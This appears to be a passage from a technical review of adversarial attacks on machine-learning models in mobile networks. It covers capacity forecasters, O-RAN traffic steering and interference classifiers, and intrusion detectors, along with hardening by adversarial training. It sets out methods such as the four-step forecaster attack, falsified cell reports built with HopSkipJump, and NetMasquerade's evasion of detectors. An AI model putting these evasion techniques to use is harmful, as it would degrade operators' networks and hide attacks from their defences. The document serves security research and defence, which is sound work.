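Low-latency queues of this kind also reduce the developer's motive to cheat. Priority helps some packets at the expense of others and, according to the RFC Editor's L4S document, expedited forwarding stops helping once most of the traffic at a bottleneck needs low latency. Until then, a false label is worth having. IETF's *Non-Queue-Building PHB* (2023), a draft for access networks that also discusses mobile ones, instead proposes a separate queue without priority for flows that tend not to build queues. Delay is low there because the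 senders avoid building a queue, so a bulk transfer that joins them gains little, and it risks ejection if the operator also uses queue protection. This wouldn't deter an attacker who controls a compromised router, since the attacker loses nothing when the disguised flows slow down.

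## What happens when the attacked model steers traffic or forecasts demand?

Operators also use learned models that take traffic totals and radio measurements as input instead of single flows. Examples are the data a cell (the area that one base station antenna covers) carried in ten minutes and the strength of its signal at each phone. One kind of model predicts how much traffic a cell will carry in the next few minutes, so that the operator can reserve enough capacity. Another helps decide which of several nearby cells should serve a phone. Padding one voice call hardly changes a cell's total, so the attacker has to change the total in another way, for example by sending traffic from many devices, or falsify the measurements before they reach the model.

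A mistake by one of these models can also affect more people than a single mislabelled flow does, because a forecast that is too low can leave everyone in the cell short of capacity.

### The cost of too little and too much

A capacity forecaster predicts how much capacity a cell or service needs. An ordinary forecasting model treats errors of 10% too high and 10% too low as equally bad, but they affect an operator very differently. Spare capacity wastes some money, while too little capacity breaks the service level the operator has promised its customers (an SLA violation), which can lead to financial penalties.

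Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, attacked forecasters trained with a cost function that reflects this difference. If *ŷ* is the capacity the model allocates, *y* is the actual demand and *z* = *ŷ* − *y* is the margin between them, the cost is

- α − δ*z* if *z* ≤ 0
- α − *z*/δ if 0 < *z* ≤ αδ
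- *z* − αδ if *z* > αδ.

They set α to 1 and δ to 0.1, and scaled the traffic so that 0 is the lowest load in the training data and 1 is the highest. The table shows some costs for a demand of 0.50.

| Allocated capacity | Margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.49 | −0.01 | 1.001 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The best allocation is 0.1 above demand. Falling short by 0.01 costs as much as allocating 1.1 too much, which is more than the cell's whole normal range. A large shortfall costs barely more than a tiny one, so an attacker who wants to raise the cost only has to push the allocation slightly below demand.

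### Three constraints on a live attack

In the experiments, the forecaster uses a cell's last six load measurements to set the capacity for the next interval. Each new measurement replaces the oldest one and triggers another forecast. A standard gradient attack such as PGD would alter all six measurements separately for each forecast. An attacker can't do this on a live network.

Each measurement appears in six successive inputs and must have the same value in all of them, so an attacker can't raise the eight o'clock load for one forecast and lower it for the next. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) presents a method that respects this constraint by combining the gradients from all the inputs that contain a measurement to compute a single change to it. When the perturbations were used against a model other than the one used to compute them, this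 method outperformed even methods without the constraint.

The operator has also already recorded five of the six measurements by the time the attacker acts, so the attacker can change only the current one.

Finally, the attacker doesn't know the demand that the forecast is supposed to match, because it hasn't happened yet. Someone who disguises a voice call knows its true label, but someone attacking a forecaster can't be sure whether an allocation of 0.50 would be too high or too low.

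### The attack in four steps

Miermont and colleagues reduce the attacker's choice to three options. The attacker can raise the current load by a fixed amount ε, lower it by ε or leave it alone. In each interval they

1. predict the next interval's demand with a forecasting model of their own
2. query the target with all three versions of the current load
3. compute the cost of each resulting allocation, using the predicted demand
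4. apply the change with the highest cost, or none if both changes would lower it.

The next table uses invented numbers for two cells. In both, the attacker predicts a demand of 0.45 and can change the load by 0.1.

| Change to current load | Cell A: allocation | Cell A: cost | Cell B: allocation | Cell B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Add 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
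| Remove 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.001 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

In cell A, the attacker removes traffic and the allocation drops just below demand. In cell B, the margin is too wide for that, so the attacker adds traffic and makes the operator waste more capacity. This works only if the prediction is fairly good. If demand in cell A turns out to be 0.40, the allocation of 0.44 still covers it and there is no violation.

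The attacker could follow the load by monitoring the control channels that a base station uses to signal when phones should receive data. These channels are unencrypted, and researchers have published tools that estimate a cell's traffic from them. The attacker also needs either the forecaster's outputs, which few outsiders could get, or a surrogate model trained on the observed traffic.

An attacker with enough devices on the network can easily add traffic. Removing it is much harder, and Miermont and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally considered impractical. They suggest that the attacker keep some devices transmitting all the time and disconnect them when the load should fall. To cut the peak by 10%, these devices must already be sending that much traffic. Violations usually require a lower forecast, so the most harmful change also takes the most resources to prepare.

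### Milan and the ITU data

Miermont and colleagues ran the attack on two datasets of recorded traffic. Telecom Italia collected the first in Milan in late 2013, and they used ten-minute measurements from 25 squares of a grid over the city centre. The second came from a 2024 forecasting challenge by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and they used hourly data from 30 cells of 5G base stations. Each cell had its own forecaster, a simplified version of a convolutional network called DeepCog.

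The table gives the results for changes of 10% of peak traffic, with the more accurate of two simulated attackers.

| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost before the attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean cost under attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| SLA violations before the attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| SLA violations under attack | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Average change in the forecasts | 20.83% | 17.16% |

Violations rose 3.6-fold on the Milan data but only 1.9-fold on the ITU data, although the attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts. Before the attack, the forecasters had the same average cost, but for different reasons. Many of the Milan forecasts were just above demand, as in cell A, so a small decrease turned them into violations. The ITU forecasts were more often well above demand, as in cell B, and the attack mostly raised them further.

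Each violation costs about 1, so the additional violations account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.18 cost increase in Milan and 0.02 of the 0.10 increase on the ITU data. The rest comes from wasted capacity and from allocations that met demand but left too little margin. An operator could guard against violations by reserving more capacity, but it would pay for that capacity even when nobody attacked.

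The attack had most of its effect on the next forecast. The one after that was still noticeably worse, and the effect faded as the altered measurements dropped out of the input, which takes an hour in the Milan data. Choosing each change to harm only the next forecast probably shortened the effect.

Operators retrain forecasters on recent traffic, so Miermont and colleagues also trained models entirely on attacked Milan data and tested them on clean data. With changes of 20% of peak traffic, random additions and removals raised the cost by 0.25, while changes chosen by the more accurate attacker raised it by only 0.02. They suggest that well-chosen changes follow a consistent pattern that a model can still learn from. An attacker who wanted lasting harm would do better to add and remove traffic at random.

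### How good the attacker's forecasts were

Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecasts without a forecasting model, by adding random errors to the true future demand, with larger errors at busier times. They chose a mean squared error of 0.025 for the more accurate attacker, in line with published forecasting results, and 0.10 for the less accurate one. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.16 and 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1.

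These simulated errors average out to zero, whereas a real forecasting model might make the same mistake every day, such as lagging behind the morning rush. Miermont and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attackers with a given mean squared error. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the future raised the Milan cost to as much as 3.1 times its original level, compared with 2.4 times for the more accurate of the imperfect attackers. All the attackers did better than random changes, and doubling the size of the changes from 5% to 10% of the peak mattered more than the quality of the forecasts.

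An SLA violation here means the allocated capacity was below the recorded demand. The experiments had no network in which packets could be lost, so they don't show how much a customer would notice. The authors' institute lists the paper in its repository with the date 30 June 2026 and no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed yet.

### How an O-RAN controller steers phones

Radio networks traditionally came from a single vendor, with closed interfaces between the parts. AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT Docomo and Orange founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to develop open interfaces, so that operators could combine equipment and software from different suppliers. In such a network, a software platform called an O-RAN controller hosts control applications. Applications called xApps make decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and slower applications handle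 longer-term tasks such as policies and model training. xApps can come from different companies, and they read measurements from a shared database.

One of the controller's tasks is traffic steering, which means choosing which cell serves each phone. A phone is often in range of several cells, and the one with the strongest signal may be overloaded. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common open-source implementation makes this choice. Cells regularly report their own load and the signal quality and data rates of their phones. One xApp searches these reports for phones with unusually poor service. For each such phone, a second xApp predicts the service quality it would get from each neighbouring cell. A third compares the predictions and decides whether to move the phone.

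The controller has to treat the reports as accurate. That was reasonable when one company ran the whole network, but operators increasingly share sites and equipment, and one operator's phones may use another's cells.

### A cell that falsifies its reports

Aizikovich and colleagues describe an attack called APATE, in which the attacker runs one of the cells. They assume that a phone's home operator pays whichever operator serves the phone, so the attacker earns more by attracting more phones. Someone who compromised a cell through its supply chain could run the same attack just to cause disruption.

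The attacker knows which steering method the network uses and trains a surrogate of the model that predicts service quality. The attacker then uses HopSkipJump, a black-box method that needs only labels, so Aizikovich and colleagues sorted the predictions into four categories from poor to excellent. HopSkipJump starts from a report whose prediction is already in the desired category and moves it towards the true report until the category is about to change. It then tests nearby points to estimate the direction of the boundary and repeats the process. This produces a false report that is close to the true one but gets a better prediction. The cell sends the false report to the controller, which directs more phones to that cell.

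This is much simpler than disguising a flow, because the cell only has to write down different numbers. The main limit is that the numbers should look plausible beside the other reports. (Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector for implausible reports, called MARRS.)

The attack was tested on six simulated cells with 50 phones. Only cell 5 was malicious in one scenario, and both cells 1 and 5 were malicious in the other. The table shows the average number of phones each cell served.

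| Cell | Honest reports | Cell 5 attacks | Honest reports, second scenario | Cells 1 and 5 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

In the first scenario, cell 5's allocation rose from 4.27 phones to 10.61, an increase of 148.5%. Aizikovich and colleagues report it as "248.5% greater", but the new allocation is 248.5% of the old one. Cell 6 lost 6.13 phones on average, nearly as many as cell 5 gained. With two attackers, cell 6 lost about half of its phones.

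### What the simulated network can show

This test connected the real open-source controller to the simulated network in a closed loop, so when the controller moved a phone, the simulator's next reports reflected the change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false reports can change steering decisions repeatedly, which a test of the prediction model alone couldn't show.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, because the phones moved around one small layout and the results come from two scenarios. A real cell can only serve phones that receive its signal, and a network with more cells, other steering software or stricter handover rules could give very different numbers. Aizikovich and colleagues also compared the attack only with honest reporting. A cell that crudely exaggerated its performance might have attracted just as many phones, in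 which case the surrogate and HopSkipJump would matter mostly for avoiding detection.

The harm to users is also unclear. In the first scenario, the attack spread the phones more evenly, because cell 5 had been nearly empty and cell 6 had been one of the two busiest. Some phones presumably got a weaker signal from cell 5 than they would have from cell 6, but they may have shared the cell with fewer others. The published results include phone counts but not data rates or delays, so they are better evidence that an operator could divert revenue than that service would degrade.

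### Earlier attacks on the controller

Research on such attacks began with *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022), which listed who might attack a learned model in an O-RAN network and what access each attack would need. Habler and colleagues also used the HopSkipJump attack on a random forest that rated signals in the steering software. In their example, the forest rated a signal as poor although its measurements met the experts' thresholds for excellent. A mistake like that could make the controller look for a new cell for a phone that didn't need one. The software worked only on fixed data at the time, so the test showed a wrong rating but no effect on a network.

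In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked an xApp that classifies radio interference. The base station uses the xApp's label to choose a countermeasure, so a wrong label leads to the wrong countermeasure. If the label is a steady tone from another transmitter, the base station moves to a different frequency. If the label is a signal that sweeps across frequencies, the base station packs fewer bits into each radio symbol, which makes the transmission slower but more resistant to noise.

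The attacker was a malicious xApp that altered images of the radio signal in the controller's shared database. It had white-box access to the classifier, whose accuracy on simulated signals was 99.9%. PGD reduced this to zero while changing each pixel by at most 4%, and the single-step gradient method reduced it to about the level of random guessing. In a simulated 5G network, both attacks lowered average capacity and increased the number of lost bits, and PGD lowered capacity more than the single-step method did. Sapavath and colleagues plot these effects but don't give figures for them.

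Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, tested the same idea on real radio equipment, using one base station, one device and one jammer. Their malicious xApp was meant to make a jammed signal look clean, so that the base station would keep sending at the highest rate instead of adapting to the jamming. The accuracy of a classifier that used images of the signal fell from 98% to 0%. The accuracy of another, which used four performance measurements, including throughput and the share of data blocks with errors, fell from 97.9% to 3.7%.

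In the radio test, the device sent data for 90 seconds without jamming and 90 seconds with it. Throughput fell and the error rate rose under attack, but these results also appear only as graphs. The single-step method did slightly more damage to the network than five steps of PGD, the opposite of the result in the simulated network. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to PGD taking longer, since the attacker has to alter the newest database entry before the classifier reads it. The cycle from measurement to decision took 546 milliseconds with images and 56 milliseconds with the four measurements.

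Both experiments give the attacker a lot of power. Chiejina and colleagues consider white-box access realistic because O-RAN is open, but open interfaces don't reveal how another company's model works. The O-RAN Alliance's security group lists tampering with the data that xApps use among the threats. Still, an xApp that can overwrite any measurement in the database hardly needs careful perturbations unless somebody checks the data. Chiejina and colleagues also used strong jamming signals so that a wrong label would clearly harm the network. With weaker interference, the same mistake would probably be less harmful. They also tested distillation, a way of retraining the classifier to resist such attacks.

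### Learned steering and slicing

Some controllers use reinforcement learning to assign phones to cells. These models have no correct label, so an attack on them needs a different goal from an attack on a classifier. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) examines an xApp that scores possible assignments with a graph neural network, whose input is the connections between phones and cells. The attack searches for inputs that make the model crowd phones into a few cells, where each phone gets a low data rate, while other cells stay underused. Merely changing a phone's assignment might achieve little, since its second-best cell is often nearly as good as its best.

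This comes closer to deliberate congestion than APATE, which is only meant to attract phones to one cell. Its strongest version assumes that the attacker has compromised the xApp and can alter the model's inputs directly. In their review of attacks on learned steering, Aizikovich and colleagues write that PGD reduces coverage by up to 50% and jamming by up to 25%. A jammer needs no access to the controller because it worsens the phones' real measurements, which the cells then report accurately.

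A slicing model divides a cell's radio capacity among virtual networks (slices), so a report that understates one slice's demand could leave that slice short of capacity. Aizikovich and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Groen and colleagues in which an attacker on the link between the cells and the controller fed false reports to a slicing xApp. No study from 2026 seems to have attacked a slicing model directly. *Plan2Cleanse* (May 2026), which proposes a defence against triggers hidden in reinforcement-learning models during training, still cites the interference experiments of 2023 and 2024 when discussing threats to learned O-RAN applications.

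## How do misclassified flows open security gaps?

An intrusion detection system can label an attack benign and let it through. It can also label ordinary traffic malicious, in which case the operator blocks a customer's connection or an analyst spends hours investigating a false alarm. Most attackers want their attacks labeled benign. But someone who controls a router can get other people's calls labeled malicious by delaying their packets, and anybody can send harmless traffic that resembles an attack, so that analysts miss the real alarms among the false ones.

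### Missed attacks and false alarms

Missed attacks and false alarms interact because malicious flows are usually rare. Suppose a hypothetical detector checks 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign flows, it misses 10 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms each day.

| | Ordinary day | 95% of attacks evade | Another 1% of benign flows flagged |
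|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 990 | 50 | 990 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 950 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 | 109,989 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

When attackers evade the detector, the number of alarms falls by less than a tenth, so an operator who monitors only the total might not notice. When false alarms increase, the detector still catches nearly every attack, but analysts have to go through about 112 alarms to find each real one, compared with 11 on an ordinary day.

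If the system blocks traffic automatically, the harm depends on whether it drops individual packets or blocks the sender's address. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* that detectors often drop suspicious packets without blocking the address, because many legitimate users may share it. If an operator does block the address, one infected subscriber could cause the others who share it to lose service.

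### Scans, botnet control and floods

A scan sends small probes to many addresses to find open ports or vulnerable software. A missed scan does no immediate damage, but the attacker learns which devices to infect and the operator loses an early warning. Some scans can be detected without a machine-learning classifier. In a message that mel quoted on the NANOG network operators' mailing list in January 2026, William Herrin said he used to log customers' port scans of unused address space. Padding and delay don't change a packet's destination, so they wouldn't hide a scan from this method.

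Infected devices also contact a control server for instructions. This traffic can be very light (0.06 Mb/s in one of Liu and colleagues' recordings), but a single missed connection can keep a device available for many later attacks. A missed control flow may do far more harm than a missed probe, although each counts as one flow in an attack success rate.

In a flood, many infected devices send traffic to one target at once. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) describes a common defence, in which a scrubbing centre filters the traffic before it reaches the target. Suppose a 10 Gb/s flood targets a customer with a 1 Gb/s link. If the filter removes 98% of the flood, 200 Mb/s gets through and the customer can probably keep working. If the attacker disguises the traffic so that the filter removes only 5%, 9.5 Gb/s arrives and the link drops about nine packets in ten,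 including legitimate ones. The flood uses the operator's capacity on the way to the scrubbing centre in either case, but evasion also adds load to the links between the centre and the customer.

A flood of that size is still obvious from the link's traffic counters, but because the attack flows are labelled benign, the operator has lost a way to separate them from legitimate traffic. It may have to limit or discard everything sent to the target, including legitimate traffic.

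Real floods have also harmed networks that weren't their targets. Netscout reports that attacks above 1 Tb/s from infected customer equipment significantly disrupted broadband networks, and that floods of more than 4 billion packets per second made router line cards fail. A filter at the target's end doesn't protect the network where such traffic starts. These floods show the damage unfiltered traffic can do, but they aren't known to have evaded a learned model.

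### Learning from blocked traffic

NetMasquerade, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, uses reinforcement learning and needs only the detector's final decision, like Amoeba. But Amoeba splits and pads packets, so it needs the receiver to reassemble them, which the victim of an attack won't do. NetMasquerade only changes the time between packets and adds packets that the receiver will discard.

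The attacker first sends test traffic past the detector and infers from the replies whether it got through. This traffic has the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack but harmless contents. One model, trained on more than a million ordinary flows from an internet backbone, has learned to fill in missing packet sizes and gaps, much as a language model fills in a missing word. A second model chooses where to make each change, and the first supplies a value typical of benign traffic. The second model's reward is

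*r* = *r*_E + β·*r*_D + γ·*r*_M,

where *r*_E measures whether the flow got through, *r*_D is a penalty for each change and *r*_M is a penalty for weakening the attack. The weights β and γ set how much the penalties count. For floods, *r*_M depends on the sending rate.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of malicious traffic: two scans, two floods, four botnets and four attacks inside encrypted web traffic. The table gives the average share of this traffic that each detector missed. The two random methods made as many changes as NetMasquerade.

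| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and added packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (frequency patterns) | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
| FlowLens (random forest) | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon (decision trees for network switches) | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent network on packet sizes and gaps | 12.6% | 44.9% | 97.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron on flow features | 22.2% | 50.3% | 96.3% |
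| Kitsune (learns only benign traffic) | 11.7% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

The overall average is 96.65%. (The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but only the 91.8% in its results table fits that average.) The lowest result was 74.75%, for spam against the multilayer perceptron. Random changes alone got past the detectors about half the time, so attackers can exploit much of the weakness without a sophisticated method.

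The evidence that the attacks still worked is strongest for the floods, because their distribution of sending rates hardly changed. For the other attacks, the main evidence is that NetMasquerade leaves the original contents unchanged. Liu and colleagues replayed recorded traffic and did not attack a live detector.

Most of the detectors were trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign flows. Each detector's alarm threshold was chosen on separate validation data to give the highest F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Benign flows vastly outnumber attacks on a real network, so an operator would probably need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down, which would make evasion easier. However, NetMasquerade can't learn from a system that only raises alarms.

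The attack requires fairly modest resources. Training the first model took about 75 hours on a server with one graphics processor, but an attacker can do this in advance. Training the second model typically took an hour per target. NetMasquerade made at most 10 changes to a flow and usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 test flows. Against NetBeacon, it reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 test flows and 88.9% after 1,000. When 5% of the feedback was wrong, the success rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points on average.

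NetMasquerade produced 4,239 packets per second on one server, so generating a flood of 4 billion packets per second in real time would take about 940,000 such servers. An attacker would more likely prepare a few traffic patterns in advance for all the infected devices to replay, though the repetition might reveal the flood.

### The cable industry's 2024 test

Earlier tests often reported even higher success rates, but they relied on changes that no attacker could make. In *Gremlins in the Network*, written for CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, Haefner and Schwenke (2024) tested four detectors. They drew equal numbers of benign and malicious flows from a public collection of 75 million. On unaltered traffic, a multilayer perceptron was 98.3% accurate and a random forest was 99.7% accurate. The other two detectors, trained only on benign traffic, were 78% and 79% accurate.

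Haefner and Schwenke then altered the features of malicious flows with several search and gradient methods. When they kept the source and destination addresses fixed, the perceptron labeled at least 99.9% of the altered flows benign under every method, and the random forest labeled at least 94% benign. The other two detectors mislabeled between 24% and 100%, depending on the method.

One published example began as a denial-of-service flow to port 80, the usual port for web traffic. The altered version goes to port 2615 and uses a different protocol, so it would no longer reach the web server. If the columns are in the dataset's usual order, it also contains 21 reply packets with a total of zero bytes. Haefner and Schwenke acknowledge that keeping only the addresses constant is insufficient. Their results show that the models' decision boundaries were easy to cross, but are weak evidence that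 real attacks could have crossed them.

### A 73-point fall

The same problem affects a June 2026 comparison, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Raj, Bastian and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a random forest on 1.2 million flows from connected household and office devices. They altered the test flows with the single-step gradient method and with 40 steps of PGD. Features were standardised, so ε = 0.01 let each one move by up to a hundredth of its standard deviation.

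| Test | Convolutional | Recurrent | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Single step, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| Single step, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest had been the most accurate model, but it lost 73 percentage points of accuracy at the smallest perturbation. Raj and colleagues attribute this drop to the forest's threshold tests, which a tiny change can flip, and recommend convolutional networks for real deployments.

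The forest's 26.8% accuracy nearly matches the share of benign flows in the test set, 26.9%. A model that labelled every flow benign would get that 26.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.114, close to the forest's 0.116. The forest therefore probably let almost every altered attack through, although Raj and colleagues write that it also failed to recognise benign traffic.

But the changes could not be made to real traffic. The 30 features included the flow's identifier, its protocol number and the time of the recording, and the single-step method can shift all of them at once and independently. Raj and colleagues argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes this small, but later concede that both methods "will still result in broken network packet samples".

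The time feature might explain much of the collapse. Researchers who build such datasets usually run each attack in its own time slot, so a forest can learn to tell attacks apart by when they were recorded. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would be about 14 minutes, enough to move a flow out of its slot. A real attacker could easily start 14 minutes later, but a forest that fails for that reason has learned the laboratory's schedule, and it would fail on new traffic even if no attacker tried to evade it. Repeating the test without the time and identifier columns would show how much they matter.

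The comparison also provides little evidence about convolutional networks. The model labeled convolutional has six fully connected layers and no convolution, and the recurrent network received all 30 features in a single step, so it had no sequence to process. Raj and colleagues also attacked the forest differently from the networks. They had no gradient for the forest, so they reused the flows they had computed on the convolutional network.

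Very high accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee stability under small numerical changes. It remains unclear whether attackers could cause the 73-point fall and whether operators should avoid random forests.

### Hiding botnet control in encrypted DNS

*Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features altered in this way break basic rules. It studied malware that hides its control traffic in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

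The malware and its operator generate the same long list of random-looking domain names, and the operator registers one. The infected device tries names until one works. An internet provider could once spot the many failed lookups, but DNS over HTTPS encrypts them, so a detector can use only packet sizes, counts and directions. The study also covered DNS tunnelling, which hides outgoing data inside lookups.

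The detector was a small multilayer perceptron that used the first 16 packets of each flow. Elizalde and colleagues tried to make it label malicious flows as ordinary encrypted DNS or ordinary web traffic. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) directly on the features, then repeated it with a second neural network that had learned what real flows look like and pulled the altered features towards those of real flows.

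| Desired label | PGD on the features | PGD with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS | 92.3% | 52.5% |
| Web traffic | 99.9% | 20.7% |
| Average number of broken rules | about 5 | about 3.6 |

Even with the second network, no altered flow obeyed all the rules. The most common violation was that the client and server packet counts didn't add up to 16. The 52.5% and 20.7% figures therefore suggest how quickly success falls as the features become more plausible, but they are not success rates for real attacks. A search that enforced every rule might lower the success rate further, but it might also find flows that this method missed, as PANTS does by working with packets.

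The study is also a counterexample to the advice against random forests. When Elizalde and colleagues gave a forest the flows they had computed on the perceptron, it labelled at most about 80% as web and 30 to 35% as encrypted DNS. The forest resisted these flows better than the perceptron did, but a forest did much worse in the June comparison, so the ranking evidently depends on the data and features. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026) focuses on attacks that transfer between detectors.

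### Why rare attacks suffer most

A model trained on very few examples of an attack has little basis for deciding where that class ends. It may recognise those examples but miss a version with slightly different timing. Raj and colleagues copied the examples during training, which gives them more weight but adds no variety. The model still assigns most of the feature space around them to common classes, so a small perturbation can change the label.

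Their dataset had only five or six flows of ARP spoofing, in which a machine on a local network claims another machine's address. They also gave rare classes more weight in training, using

*w*_c = *N* / (*C* · *n*_c),

where *N* is the number of training flows, *C* the number of classes and *n*_c the number of flows in the class. Before any copying, five ARP spoofing flows would each get a weight of about 16,400, compared with 0.23 for a port scan. A model trained this way has a strong incentive to predict the rare class whenever it is in doubt, which causes false alarms.

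The test results show this most clearly for UDP floods, which had 142 test flows. Before any adversarial attack, the convolutional and recurrent networks had F1 scores of just 0.34 and 0.52 for these floods, while the random forest scored 0.97. The test set contained only one ARP spoofing flow, far too few to measure how an adversarial attack changes detection. The random forest missed it. The networks' F1 scores of 0.041 and 0.095 for the class mean that both found it but also raised 47 and 19 false alarms, respectively.

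Rarity isn't the only reason a class of attack is easy to disguise. Raj and colleagues found that scanning attacks were among the easiest to disguise, even though port scans were the most common class in the data. Disguising the traffic barely affected detection of password guessing, which made up only 3% of the test flows.

Overall accuracy barely reflects failures on rare classes. A model that missed all 142 UDP flood flows would lose less than 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. The number of flows is also a poor measure of traffic volume, because a port scan can produce thousands of flows with a packet or two each, while one flow in a flood can carry millions of packets.

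## How far can the classifier itself be hardened?

An operator that can compute disguised flows can also retrain its classifier on them, using their correct labels. This adversarial training helps the model recognise a backup disguised as a game. The operator can also have the classifier examine more packets before labelling a flow, or remove the features that an attacker can change most easily. None of these measures guarantees that the classifier will withstand an untried attack. Researchers therefore also work on certified robustness, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

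### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss small. Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, which makes the loss small after the attacker has made the most damaging change available:

min_θ 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{*r* ∈ *S*} *L*(θ, *x* + *r*, *y*) ].

Here *x* is the model's input, *y* is its correct label, *r* is the change and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. With ten PGD steps per batch, this takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The method also needs a gradient, so it doesn't work for random forests.

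*S*, the set of perturbations used in adversarial training, usually contains every change of up to ε in each feature. Much of that set could not occur in real traffic, but training still penalises the model for its errors there.

An invented example with a single feature, the mean packet length, shows how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose game flows have means spread evenly from 200 to 700 bytes, download flows have means spread evenly from 900 to 1,300 bytes, and there are equally many of each. The classifier labels every flow with a mean below some threshold as a game. The attacker can only pad packets, raising a flow's mean by at most 150 bytes. A disguised game then has a mean of at most 850 bytes, and padding a download only makes it look less like a game. A threshold of 875 bytes therefore classifies every flow correctly, disguised or not.

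Now let *S* contain every change of up to 300 bytes in either direction. A game at 700 bytes could move to 1,000 and a download at 900 could move to 600, so every threshold misclassifies some of these inputs. With a threshold of 875 bytes, the worst-case changes cause errors on 47% of flows. A threshold of 600 bytes gives the lowest possible worst-case error rate, 40%, but it protects downloads from a reduction in size that padding can't cause. It also mislabels every game between 600 and 700 bytes, a fifth of all games, even without an attack.

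When Jin and Apostolaki trained their application classifiers on PGD's altered inputs in place of the originals, PANTS and Amoeba both succeeded less often, but accuracy on ordinary traffic fell. When they tried the milder step of fine-tuning finished models on the original training data plus PGD's inputs, accuracy held up, but the models were no harder to mislead.

The full version of training on impossible inputs made the models more robust, but they performed worse on ordinary traffic. Jin and Apostolaki write in their introduction that such training brings no significant gain in robustness, but this is true only of the milder version.

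### Fine-tuning on flows an attacker can send

PANTS also adds misleading inputs to the training data of a finished model, but its solver has made sure that the attacker could send them. In the notation from before, the aim is roughly

min_θ 𝔼₍ₚ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ *D*} *L*(θ, φ(δ(*p*)), *y*) ],

where *D* contains only changes that the attacker can make and that keep the flow usable. PANTS doesn't solve this maximum exactly. It generates several disguised versions of each training flow, adds them with their correct labels, fine-tunes the model and then attacks the new model to find further weaknesses. Because it only adds training examples, the method also works for random forests.

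Jin and Apostolaki generated between 1.16 and 180 versions per original flow, depending on the task, model and attacker. They also kept the versions that failed to mislead the model. These tend to lie closer to the boundary between classes than the original flows do, so they help the model place that boundary more precisely.

The application task has about 5,700 training flows. Generating 180 versions of each, the upper end of the range, would take a week at PANTS's typical speed of 1.7 flows per second. Jin and Apostolaki consider this speed practical because operators rarely retrain their classifiers.

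They then attacked the hardened models with PANTS, Amoeba and BAP, and compared them with models hardened on flows from Amoeba. The table shows the average improvement in robustness over the original models.

| Source of the training flows | Attacked by PANTS | Attacked by Amoeba | Attacked by BAP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS | 57.65% | 49.98% | 50.52% | 52.72% |
| Amoeba | 20.89% | 36.89% | 7.50% | 21.76% |

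The percentages appear to be relative reductions in the attack success rate. If so, an average improvement would cut an 80% success rate to about 38%. That is a substantial gain, but an attacker who can try several versions of a flow would probably still get one through.

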